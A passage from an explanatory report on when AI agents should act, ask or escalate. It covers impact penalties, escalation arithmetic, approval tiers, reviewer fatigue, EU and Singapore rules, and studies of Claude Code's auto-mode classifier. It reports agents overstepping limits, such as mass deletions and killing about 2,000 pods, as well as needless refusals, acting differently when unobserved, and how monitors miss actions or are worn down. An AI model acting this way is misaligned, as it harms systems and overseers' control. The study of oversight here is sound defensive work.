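penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|
reward        = task reward − λ × penalty / scale
```

Q_i(s, a) is the best the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in situation s. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The scale, here the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, keeps penalties comparable between situations.

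In the backup example, two such goals could be restoring the backup and saving a large new file to the disk. If the agent does nothing, it can fully achieve the first goal (a value of 1) but not the second (0), so the scale is 1. After deletion, the values are 0 and 1, and the penalty is 2. After a move, they are 0.9 and 1, and the penalty is 1.1. With λ = 0.2, deleting scores 0.60 and moving scores 0.68, so the agent again moves the backup. With λ = 1, both score below zero, so the agent does nothing.

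The second penalty uses an absolute value, so it counts gains as well as losses. This is a nuisance in the example, where the task is to free disk space, but it could be useful elsewhere. An agent that picks up a token with full permissions can achieve far more than before, and the formula would penalize that gain before the agent deleted anything.

#### Choosing a baseline

Both formulas need a baseline for comparison, and every choice of baseline has drawbacks. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the formulas penalize the agent for changes that other people make. An agent working on a reservations database might then try to stop new bookings from arriving.

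The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a volume is due for deletion tonight, and a user asks the agent to cancel the deletion. The agent cancels it and collects the reward. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the surviving volume is a deviation, because it would have been deleted without the agent. The agent can then reduce its penalty by deleting the volume itself.

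At each step, later versions of both methods compare acting now with doing nothing now. In the example, once the cancellation has happened, deleting the volume would count as a new harm.

#### Delayed effects

The stepwise comparison handles delayed effects poorly. Just after the column rename, billing and the report are unchanged, so comparing the two immediate states shows almost no damage. To catch the failed report, the agent has to simulate both futures until after the nightly run. Even then, the penalty falls only on the step that caused the harm. At the next step, doing nothing already leads to a failed report, so the agent gains nothing by restoring the old column name before the run.

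#### Later work

The first tests used small grid worlds, where a program can list every state. In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. They penalised the agent for changing its ability to pursue a single random goal, which was enough for it to finish its task and avoid many side effects. In the same year, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. They left out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so the agent had no reason to interfere with other people's changes.

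These formulas are much harder to apply to a company's systems. Nobody can list all the states those systems could be in, and calculating what remains achievable requires a model of which systems depend on which. If the model omits the partner's export, the penalty for breaking the export is zero. The penalties set how much weight an agent gives to downstream harm, but they don't identify the downstream systems.

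A team could still use a simpler version of the idea. It could list a few things the company must always be able to do, such as restore last night's backup, send invoices and deliver the partner's export. During training, it could then check in a test environment that these all still work after each action the agent takes. The checks would need to run long enough to include the nightly jobs.

### Training agents to ask or stop

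Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding completed tasks selects for agents that act. Suppose an agent is told to delete "the old branch" and three branches fit that description. If it earns 1 for deleting the right one and 0 otherwise, and asking a question ends the task, then guessing earns 1/3 on average and asking earns 0, so training on this reward teaches the agent to guess.

Suppose now that a simulated user answers the question, and that we subtract 0.1 from the reward for asking and 5 for deleting the wrong branch. Asking then earns a reward of 0.9, while guessing earns 1/3 − (2/3 × 5) = −3 on average. If only one branch fits, the small penalty for asking discourages a needless question: acting earns 1 and asking earns 0.9, so the agent goes ahead.

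This reward still doesn't account for blast radius, because every wrong deletion carries the same penalty. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of the target. If the penalty for a mistake is 0.5, the expected reward for acting is 0.925, so the agent should act. If a mistake would break other systems and the penalty is 50, the expected reward is −1.55, so the agent should ask. An agent can learn this distinction only if its training includes mistakes of both sizes and the reward penalizes the larger ones more. Ji and colleagues similarly recommend more caution for broad or irreversible commands, but they have not trained a model this way.

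Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi used simulated user replies to train language models to ask clarifying questions in ordinary conversation, judging each response by how well the conversation turned out. They also trained models to answer directly when no question was needed. The models were answering factual questions, where a wrong guess produces a wrong answer but causes no other damage. Ji and colleagues note that most research on asking questions when a request is ambiguous shares this limit.

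The safety-tuned models in AURA-Eval provide evidence on how training affects unsafe actions. Three of them can be compared with the model they were built from, although their developers trained them for broader purposes than protecting downstream systems.

| Before → after further training | Unsafe, no safe way exists | Unsafe, safe way exists | Refusals, safe way exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B → RealSafe-R1 32B | 60.6% → 36.1% | 12.8% → 13.0% | 0.4% → 10.7% |
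| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B → RealSafe-R1 14B | 66.3% → 44.2% | 13.9% → 14.1% | 0.2% → 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B → GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 57.9% → 62.9% | 15.0% → 15.4% | 4.4% → 2.7% |

The last column gives refusals as a share of the responses that judges called safe.

The RealSafe models did become more restrained. The share of unsafe actions fell by 22 to 25 percentage points where no safe way to do the task existed, but about one safe response in ten became a needless refusal. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for an agent with access to production databases. But where a safe way did exist, the extra refusals did not make the models any safer.

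GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which was trained to classify content against a written policy, acted no more safely than the original model. This suggests that training a model to judge risk does not necessarily make it act more safely. *R-Judge* found that this kind of training greatly improved models' judgements of recorded behaviour, while simple prompting failed. It did not test how the models would act as agents.

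Safety training also did not make agents reliable once oversight was gone. RealSafe-R1 32B refused to share the customer list in the original scenario but shared it in the edited one. Of its 12 cases that had been safe, 5 became unsafe, compared with 5 of 7 for the model it was built from. These are too few cases to tell whether the training helped.

The refusal column understates how much caution hinders an agent, because it counts only outright refusals. An agent that asked for confirmation before every harmless step would score perfectly. The column also leaves out responses that contained no action. STAIR-Llama3-8B, another safety-tuned model, has a refusal rate of 4.0%, but it produced no action on a further 112 of the 1,249 items, at least sometimes because it declined to give one.

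A better test of this training would use pairs of tasks that differ only in what the action affects downstream. In one version of the column rename, the nightly report reads the column, and in the other nothing does. The agent would have to check the dependencies to tell the two apart. A well-trained agent would keep the old name working or ask a question in the first version, and rename the column without asking in the second.

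## When should an action go to a person?

An action should go to a person when the harm a review is likely to prevent outweighs what the review costs. The comparison needs four quantities:

- L is the expected loss if the action runs.
- q is the share of that loss that a review would avert. Reviewers miss things, so it is less than 1.
- w is the average value lost because reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions.
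- c is the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay.

If the agent simply acts, the average cost is L. If a person reviews the action first, the average cost is (1 − q)L + w + c. Review is therefore cheaper when:

```
q × L > w + c
```

The earlier test for interrupting an agent that might do serious harm makes the same comparison, but leaves out the reviewer's time.

### The column rename again

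Suppose a review of the rename would prevent a fifth of the expected loss (q = 0.2), cost $1,000 in time and delay (c = $1,000), and never block a harmless change (w = 0).

| Effects counted | Expected loss (L) | Value of a review (qL) | Cost of a review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and nightly report only | $4,500 | $900 | $1,000 | Go ahead |
| All four downstream systems | $16,100 | $3,220 | $1,000 | Escalate |

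The decision changes because the agent followed the arrows one step further and found the invoice mailer and the partner company's export.

With these values, the agent escalates whenever L is above $5,000, so a rough estimate of L is often enough. When nobody knew how likely a failed report was to break the partner's export, L could be anywhere from $6,100 to $31,100, and the agent would escalate at either end. The value of q is a guess and should come from tests of real reviewers. But if the agent counts all four systems, a review is worth its cost if it averts more than about 6% of the loss.

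### Options besides asking

Asking a person does not help much in this example. The reviewer averts only a fifth of the loss, so the average cost, including the review, is still $13,880. The agent should look for a better option before it takes up anyone's time.

If the agent can open the queries that billing and the report send, it can start by checking whether they use the old column name. This takes a minute, changes nothing, and moves each system's probability of failure close to 0 or 1. If neither query uses the column, there is much less reason to escalate. If both do, the expected loss rises to $49,000, and the agent can tell that the plan is bad without asking a reviewer.

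Narrowing the action can also help. An agent that has to silence one noisy alert can match that alert's full name instead of a pattern that also covers other teams' alerts.

For the rename, the best choice is probably the reversible version described earlier, which keeps the old column name working. Suppose this takes $600 of extra work and leaves an expected loss of $400, perhaps because the two columns could end up holding different data. The total is $1,000, far below the cost of either renaming at once or asking first. Reviewing the safer version would reduce the expected loss by only $80, so the agent can go ahead without a review. It should still tell the user, who asked for a rename and now has two columns. Removing the old column later is a separate action that needs its own assessment.

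### Where the average misleads

The storage clean-up described earlier has a tiny chance of destroying the company's only customer records. Its expected loss is $5,000, so a review that averts a fifth of that loss saves $1,000 on average, which is exactly what the review costs. The rule therefore favors neither asking a person nor going ahead, even though the whole company is at risk. The company can still run the clean-up after a day's delay, but it can't recover the records once they are destroyed. An agent should therefore escalate any irreversible action whose worst plausible outcome exceeds a fixed limit, even if that outcome is unlikely.

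A system missing from the dependency map adds nothing to L, so an agent that searches less can act more freely. The agent can partly correct for this by scaling up its estimate. Suppose the known readers of a table carry an expected loss of $4,500, and a comparison of the code search with the access log suggests that a fifth of the readers are missing. L becomes $5,625, and a review is worth $1,125, which is just enough to justify escalating. This assumes that the missing programs resemble the known ones. If the search failed outright, the agent has no estimate to scale up, and it should escalate any action that is hard to undo.

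The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. The partner company would bear $10,000 of the rename's $16,100 expected loss, though it gains nothing from the new column name and never agreed to the risk. If the company counted only its own losses, a review would be worth $1,220, so it would skip a $1,500 review and leave the partner exposed. Including the partner's loss in L corrects the arithmetic, but the company still has no right to risk the partner's business. When an action could seriously harm people who have not accepted the risk, a person should decide.

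These exceptions need thresholds too. Almost every map has gaps, and many systems have outside users, so an agent that escalated at any sign of either would ask a person about nearly every action.

### Fixed tiers

Many companies avoid this calculation by sorting actions into tiers in advance. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, take medium-risk actions but notify an operator, and wait for approval before taking any high-risk or irreversible action.

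Tiers need far less information than the expected-loss rule, because the software only has to recognise the type of action and look up its tier. It can do this at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so an agent can't avoid review by underestimating the loss. But two actions of the same type can have very different effects. A team might well let agents rename columns on their own because a rename takes seconds to reverse, and the same tier would then apply whether the table is empty or feeds a partner company's export.

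To sort its own IT requests, Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this in a case study.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
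|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

The boundaries between tiers are less clear than they look in the table. Granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions, so the same change could fall in the most or the least automated tier, depending on how the request is labelled. Dayos counts the first tier as fully reversible, but someone whose access is revoked still knows what they have read. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates.

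Dayos plans to reconsider automating some of the banned actions as safeguards improve. An agent would need a long record without harm to justify automating them. After 300 changes without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, which is too high for an action that could destroy a database.

Permanent approvals carry a similar risk. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can save a developer's approval of a command for the rest of a project. To limit this risk, it can prompt the developer again when a later command looks suspicious, such as an approved web request with a file-writing command attached.

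Tiers work better as a minimum level of review than as the only basis for deciding whether an action goes to a person. An agent that finds serious downstream effects can then move an action to a stricter tier, but it can never move one to a looser tier based on its own estimate.

### Learned deferral

Software can also learn which cases to pass on. Decades before AI agents, C. K. Chow showed that a machine for recognising printed characters should decline to guess when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss from that error, exceeds the loss from handing the case over. This is the escalation rule with q = 1 and w = 0, so it assumes that the person is always right.

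In 2018, David Madras and colleagues described learning to defer, in which a model learns from past cases to predict whether it or a human reviewer would handle a new case better. The method takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports that more recent versions also limit each reviewer's workload or model how reviewers tire.

| Method | What it needs to know | Where it fails |
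|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss rule | Dependencies, probabilities, losses, and how much reviewers catch | Systems missing from the map count as zero |
| Fixed tiers | The type of action and its tier | Actions of the same type can have very different effects |
| Chow's rule | The chance that the automatic decision is wrong, and what an error costs | The software can be confidently wrong, and so can the reviewer |
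| Learning to defer | Records of what reviewers decided and what happened next | Disasters are rare, and new kinds of action have no record |

Learning to defer also has a gap in its data that collecting more won't necessarily fill, because when a reviewer refuses an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

Turan tested a simpler guard on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately difficult. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, a language model scored the rest, and the guard escalated every action that scored above a threshold. To catch every dangerous action, it also had to escalate nearly every safe one, and the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything.

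That result depends heavily on the penalties Turan chose, which were 1 point for escalating a safe action and 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked. Escalating all 42 safe actions would therefore add fewer penalty points than one such miss. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the outcome.

The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones did, but a learned rule will reflect the risk tolerance of whoever supplied its labels.

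### Reviewers have limited attention

The escalation rule treats each review separately, as though reviewers never got tired. Turan's model drops this assumption. Its reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, then becomes less reliable with each further one:

```
reliability at review n = 1                       if n ≤ C
                        = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)      after that, but never below 0.2
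```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is catching 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the 125 actions through this model and varied how many the guard escalated. A dangerous action got through if the guard didn't escalate it or if the reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
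|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions makes the system safer up to a point, because the guard lets fewer through without review. Beyond that point, the additional requests are mostly harmless, and reviewing them uses up attention the reviewer needs for later, dangerous ones. Even the exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so an extra review does some good in itself, but it makes the reviews that follow less reliable.

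Turan makes clear that this result comes from modelling, not a human study. The formula assumes that reviewers become less reliable as they tire, but nobody measured this. The best escalation rates also would not carry over to ordinary work. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the best rates in the model are about two-thirds as well. An agent whose actions are nearly all harmless should presumably escalate far fewer of them.

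The order of the actions also seems to matter. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, the formula would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them when the guard escalated everything. The published figures are higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the queue.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a reviewer capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the reviewer alert until about 100 harmless actions. By 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard. The simulation appears to assume that the guard always escalates the malicious action. In practice, a guard that escalates less is also more likely to let the malicious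 action through without review.

Because reviewers have limited attention, c in the escalation rule should include the harm each review does to later ones. A team that can manage 25 careful reviews a day should spend them on the actions where review gains most. Reviewing the rename is worth $3,220 and costs $1,000, so it gains $2,220. If reviewing 25 other actions would gain more than that, the agent should postpone the rename or use the version that keeps the old column name, rather than run it without review.

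### What to put in the request

A review is worth $3,220 only if the reviewer can see all four downstream systems. If the request mentions just billing and the report, the reviewer has little chance of averting the other losses. The review is then worth $900 again, which is less than it costs. A useful request for the rename might look like this:

```
Change:         rename customers.email to contact_email, in production
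Affects:        billing and invoice mailer (owner: Finance)
                nightly report (owner: Analytics)
                partner company's export (owner: partner company)
Not known:      whether the partner's systems use the column name;
                how many programs share the "reporting" account
Undoing it:     the rename takes seconds to reverse; a missed export
                or an unsent invoice can't be undone that way
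Alternatives:   add contact_email and keep email working (recommended)
Answer by:      17:00 today; the nightly report starts at 01:00
If no answer:   the column keeps its old name, and the request
                goes to the head of the data team tomorrow
```

AWS similarly recommends including the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. IMDA advises keeping requests short, since few reviewers will read a long log, and including the risk and perhaps a confidence score. The agent's written reasoning may be unreliable, as IMDA also warns, so the reviewer should give more weight to checkable facts, such as the list of affected systems.

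An explanation can describe a command correctly and still omit its effect on other systems. In a CodeBuddy example that IMDA quotes, the agent proposes to back up a database with the program `mysqldump` and tells the user this is "a read-only operation". The backup leaves the data unchanged, but by default `mysqldump` locks the tables it copies, so a busy reservations program might be unable to save bookings until the backup finishes. The "Affects" line in the request is meant to catch this kind of omission.

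The reviewer also needs a way to answer that suits the decision. IMDA suggests a simple yes or no for straightforward actions, the chance to edit a complex plan, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. For the rename, the most useful answer would be to choose the recommended alternative, so the form should offer that option as well as "approve" and "reject".

An agent should not treat a reviewer's silence as approval. IMDA recommends denying the action when no reviewer is available, and AWS suggests a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Stopping partway through a task can be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some programs using the old copy and others the new one, so it should ask before it starts, or pause only at points where both copies agree.

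### Continuing while one action waits

An agent that has to wait for an answer can usually continue with other parts of its task. To find out which, it can search its own plan in the same way that it searched the dependency graph:

1. Start from the held action and mark every later step that needs its result, directly or through other steps. These have to wait.
2. Also hold any step that would change the same target, or that would break something if the reviewer refused.
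3. Continue with the remaining steps.
4. When approval arrives, check that the target and the systems that depend on it have not changed since the request. If they have, assess the action again.
5. Run exactly the action that the reviewer approved. If the answer is no, drop the waiting steps or make a new plan.

While the rename is on hold, the agent can draft new queries for billing and update the documentation. It must not release a version of billing that reads `contact_email`, because that version would fail if the reviewer rejected the rename.

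The hold should apply to any action that would have the same effect, not only to the original command. Otherwise, an agent that can't rename the column might copy the data to a new column and delete the old one, which would break the same programs. The oversight layer can prevent this by holding all changes to the column until someone answers.

Review also costs less if the agent keeps working while it waits. If half of the $1,000 cost comes from the agent sitting idle, doing useful work instead reduces c to $500, and a review worth $900 becomes worthwhile too.

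### What the EU and Singapore expect

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

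Article 14 mostly lets companies decide which actions need approval beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, a company could meet much of the article with good monitoring and a stop button, but these would have done little to stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

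Most of the agents discussed so far probably fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent", so an agent's legal status depends on what people use it for. The paper classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but lists other rules, such as transparency duties, for coding and DevOps agents.

Critical infrastructure is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but only AI that serves as a safety component there counts as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An agent that tidies a power company's file storage would probably not qualify, even if vital systems depended on the files.

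Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July. The EU says the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety law.

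IMDA's framework is guidance rather than law, but it covers agents directly and is more specific. It suggests requiring approval in four situations:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task
- cases that the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain amount.

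All four would have been good reasons to hold the PocketOS deletion, if Crane had set a limit of his own. The column rename might trigger none of them. It is easy to reverse and within the agent's task, and nobody would know it could create liability until they traced the path to the partner company. The list therefore works best after the agent has mapped the dependencies.

IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they answer. Few rejections may mean reviewers are approving everything without reading it, but could also mean the agent rarely proposes anything harmful. To tell the difference, a team would have to examine some approved actions more closely.

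### When the affected system belongs to someone else

The company can decide to rename its own column, but it can't accept a loss on the partner's behalf, so someone who can speak for the partner should decide whether the risk to the export is acceptable. The agent's user and the owner of the customer table are usually the wrong people to ask, since they may not know that the export exists.

The official guidance offers little help with a partner company that only relies on the nightly report. Article 14 concerns the people a company chooses to oversee the system it uses. IMDA's advice on outside parties covers the agent's users and suppliers such as the model's developer.

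The request should go first to the team that looks after the report, because that team has a contact at the partner company and may know the terms of the agreement. The team can then send the partner a shorter version that describes the change, when it would happen and how it could affect the export. Neither company should need to see the other's internal systems. An automatic reply from the partner's agent should count as consent only if the partner has authorised the agent to agree to such changes.

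Giving every outside party a permanent veto would go too far, because a single partner that never replied could stop the company from ever changing its database. A contract can avoid this by setting a notice period, during which the old column name keeps working and the partner can adapt its software. Without a contract, the company can still make the change without permission if it chooses a version that doesn't affect the partner.

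A company can't ask outside users about a change if it doesn't know who they are. If it publishes data that anyone can download, it can announce the change in advance, keep the old format available for a while, and check whether people still use that format. An emergency may leave no time even for that. If the customer table were leaking personal data, the company should immediately cut off all access, including the partner's, and tell the partner. The agent could prepare both steps, but a person at the company should decide whether the leak is serious enough to justify breaking someone else's system.

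## Who checks best: a person, an automated reviewer or fixed permissions?

An automated reviewer seems to catch obviously dangerous commands far more often than a person who approves commands one at a time. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, a language model blocked 89% of such commands and people blocked 14%. The model does much worse when the danger depends on facts that the command doesn't contain, such as who owns the files it will delete. Fixed permissions are more dependable than either, but only against actions that someone ruled out in advance.

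### How auto mode checks a tool call

Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and a later version made it the default on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

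Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Tools that only read information go ahead without a check, as do some routine changes that a developer can review later.
2. Everything else, including most commands and requests to outside services, goes to the classifier. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
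4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The classifier has more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. It also checks whether the user authorised the particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

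The second look makes auto mode much less annoying but also less safe. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 dangerous actions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain malicious instructions. This also removes information the classifier needs to assess impact. If an agent searched for everything that depends on the customer table, the classifier would receive the search but not the nightly report and the partner company's export that it found. The oversight layer would have to give the classifier the dependency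 map directly. Anthropic already gives the classifier similar information for git, providing the current state of the repository before a command that could discard a developer's unsaved changes.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, and knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but the dangerous command never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

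| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two probably tend to miss the same ones.

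The testers also got worse during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue, but it explains only part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

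These rates are far below those Turan's simulation assumed. For the column rename, a $1,000 review is worthwhile only if it averts more than about 6% of the expected loss. If the testers' rates applied there, a review early in the day would pay for itself, but one after 50 prompts would not.

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they seem to read plans more carefully than individual commands. A team that wants useful human review should probably ask people to review the plan once instead of approving each step.

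Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

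This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode and the sample includes only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions, but the software flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, perhaps because agents that work alone for longer set off more alerts. The rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

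During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are units that run programs on a cluster of computers. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A developer might have caught them too, but only by reading the right prompt at the right moment, late in the session.

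There are good reasons to be cautious about the 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people would presumably check more carefully if their own database were at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, which was meant to be clearly dangerous. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

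### When the command looks ordinary

An independent test gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent in auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a system that also contains similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone. The tasks resemble those in UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues published three months later, but this paper is mainly about the permission system.

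The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe changes.

Part of the problem was that auto mode allowed 93 of the 253 changes without consulting the classifier, because they belonged to routine categories. The classifier also missed most of the unsafe changes it did check.

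| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands in Anthropic's tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions collected by Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, changes the classifier examined | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all changes | 142 | 81.0% |

Anthropic's 17% and the 81% are compatible because they come from very different actions. Anthropic took its 52 actions from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample includes only actions that someone noticed. With so few actions, the true rate for that kind of case could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. A reviewer often needs to know what else is on the system to tell them apart, and much of that information is in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't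 receive.

Anthropic's analysis of its own misses supports the same conclusion. In most of those it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as permission. Ambiguous tasks repeatedly lead to this mistake. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

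The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test in April 2026. The figure also doesn't show that people would have done better, because no human reviewers judged the same actions. Auto mode may have helped slightly in this test. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with it and 38 with no permission checks, but with one run per task, that difference could easily be chance.

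#### The effect of blast radius

Ji and colleagues also varied how many objects the instruction could match, which they call blast radius. The miss rate was 94.4% when the user named a single object and 77.6% for the broadest wording. They say the confidence intervals for these figures do not overlap, but the published intervals do (83–100% and 66–89%). The mix of tasks also changed between levels. Within the job-cancellation tasks alone, the miss rates showed no trend across the three broader levels (57%, 46% and 58%).

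There is only weak evidence that the classifier is more likely to flag bulk operations. If it is, that would help in cases like the 2,000 pods but not with the column rename, which changes only one object and causes damage downstream.

A production setting had a clearer effect. When the task involved a high-impact system, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier seems to have become stricter overall without getting much better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

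#### Showing the reviewer what the command does

A reviewer might do better with more evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a settings file. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which it will delete, however carefully they read it.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, then gives a short report to a language model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

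The fairest comparison was inside Claude Code, where the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept everything else the same. Across 682 varied tasks, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Across 102 tasks where the harm lay in a program that the command started, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The agent and the reviewer both used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the figures for auto mode do not describe the product as Anthropic supplies it.

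Wu and colleagues also tested whether a prediction could replace the trial run. They used the 102 tasks and a harmless version of each, with the same request and command. These figures come from running Caper in the researchers' own software.

| What the reviewer saw besides the conversation | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
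| The effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predictions, the reviewer prevented slightly more harm but still blocked more than half of the harmless commands. It approved nearly all of them when given the observed effects. This is a strong argument for using a real preview wherever possible.

Caper would not have helped with the column rename, because the company's database is outside the container and the nightly report does not fail until hours later.

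### What a human reviewer can add

The best argument for human review is that people know things no automated reviewer has access to, such as which branch they meant by "the old branch" or what the company agreed with a partner. A person, unlike a classifier, can also have the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf.

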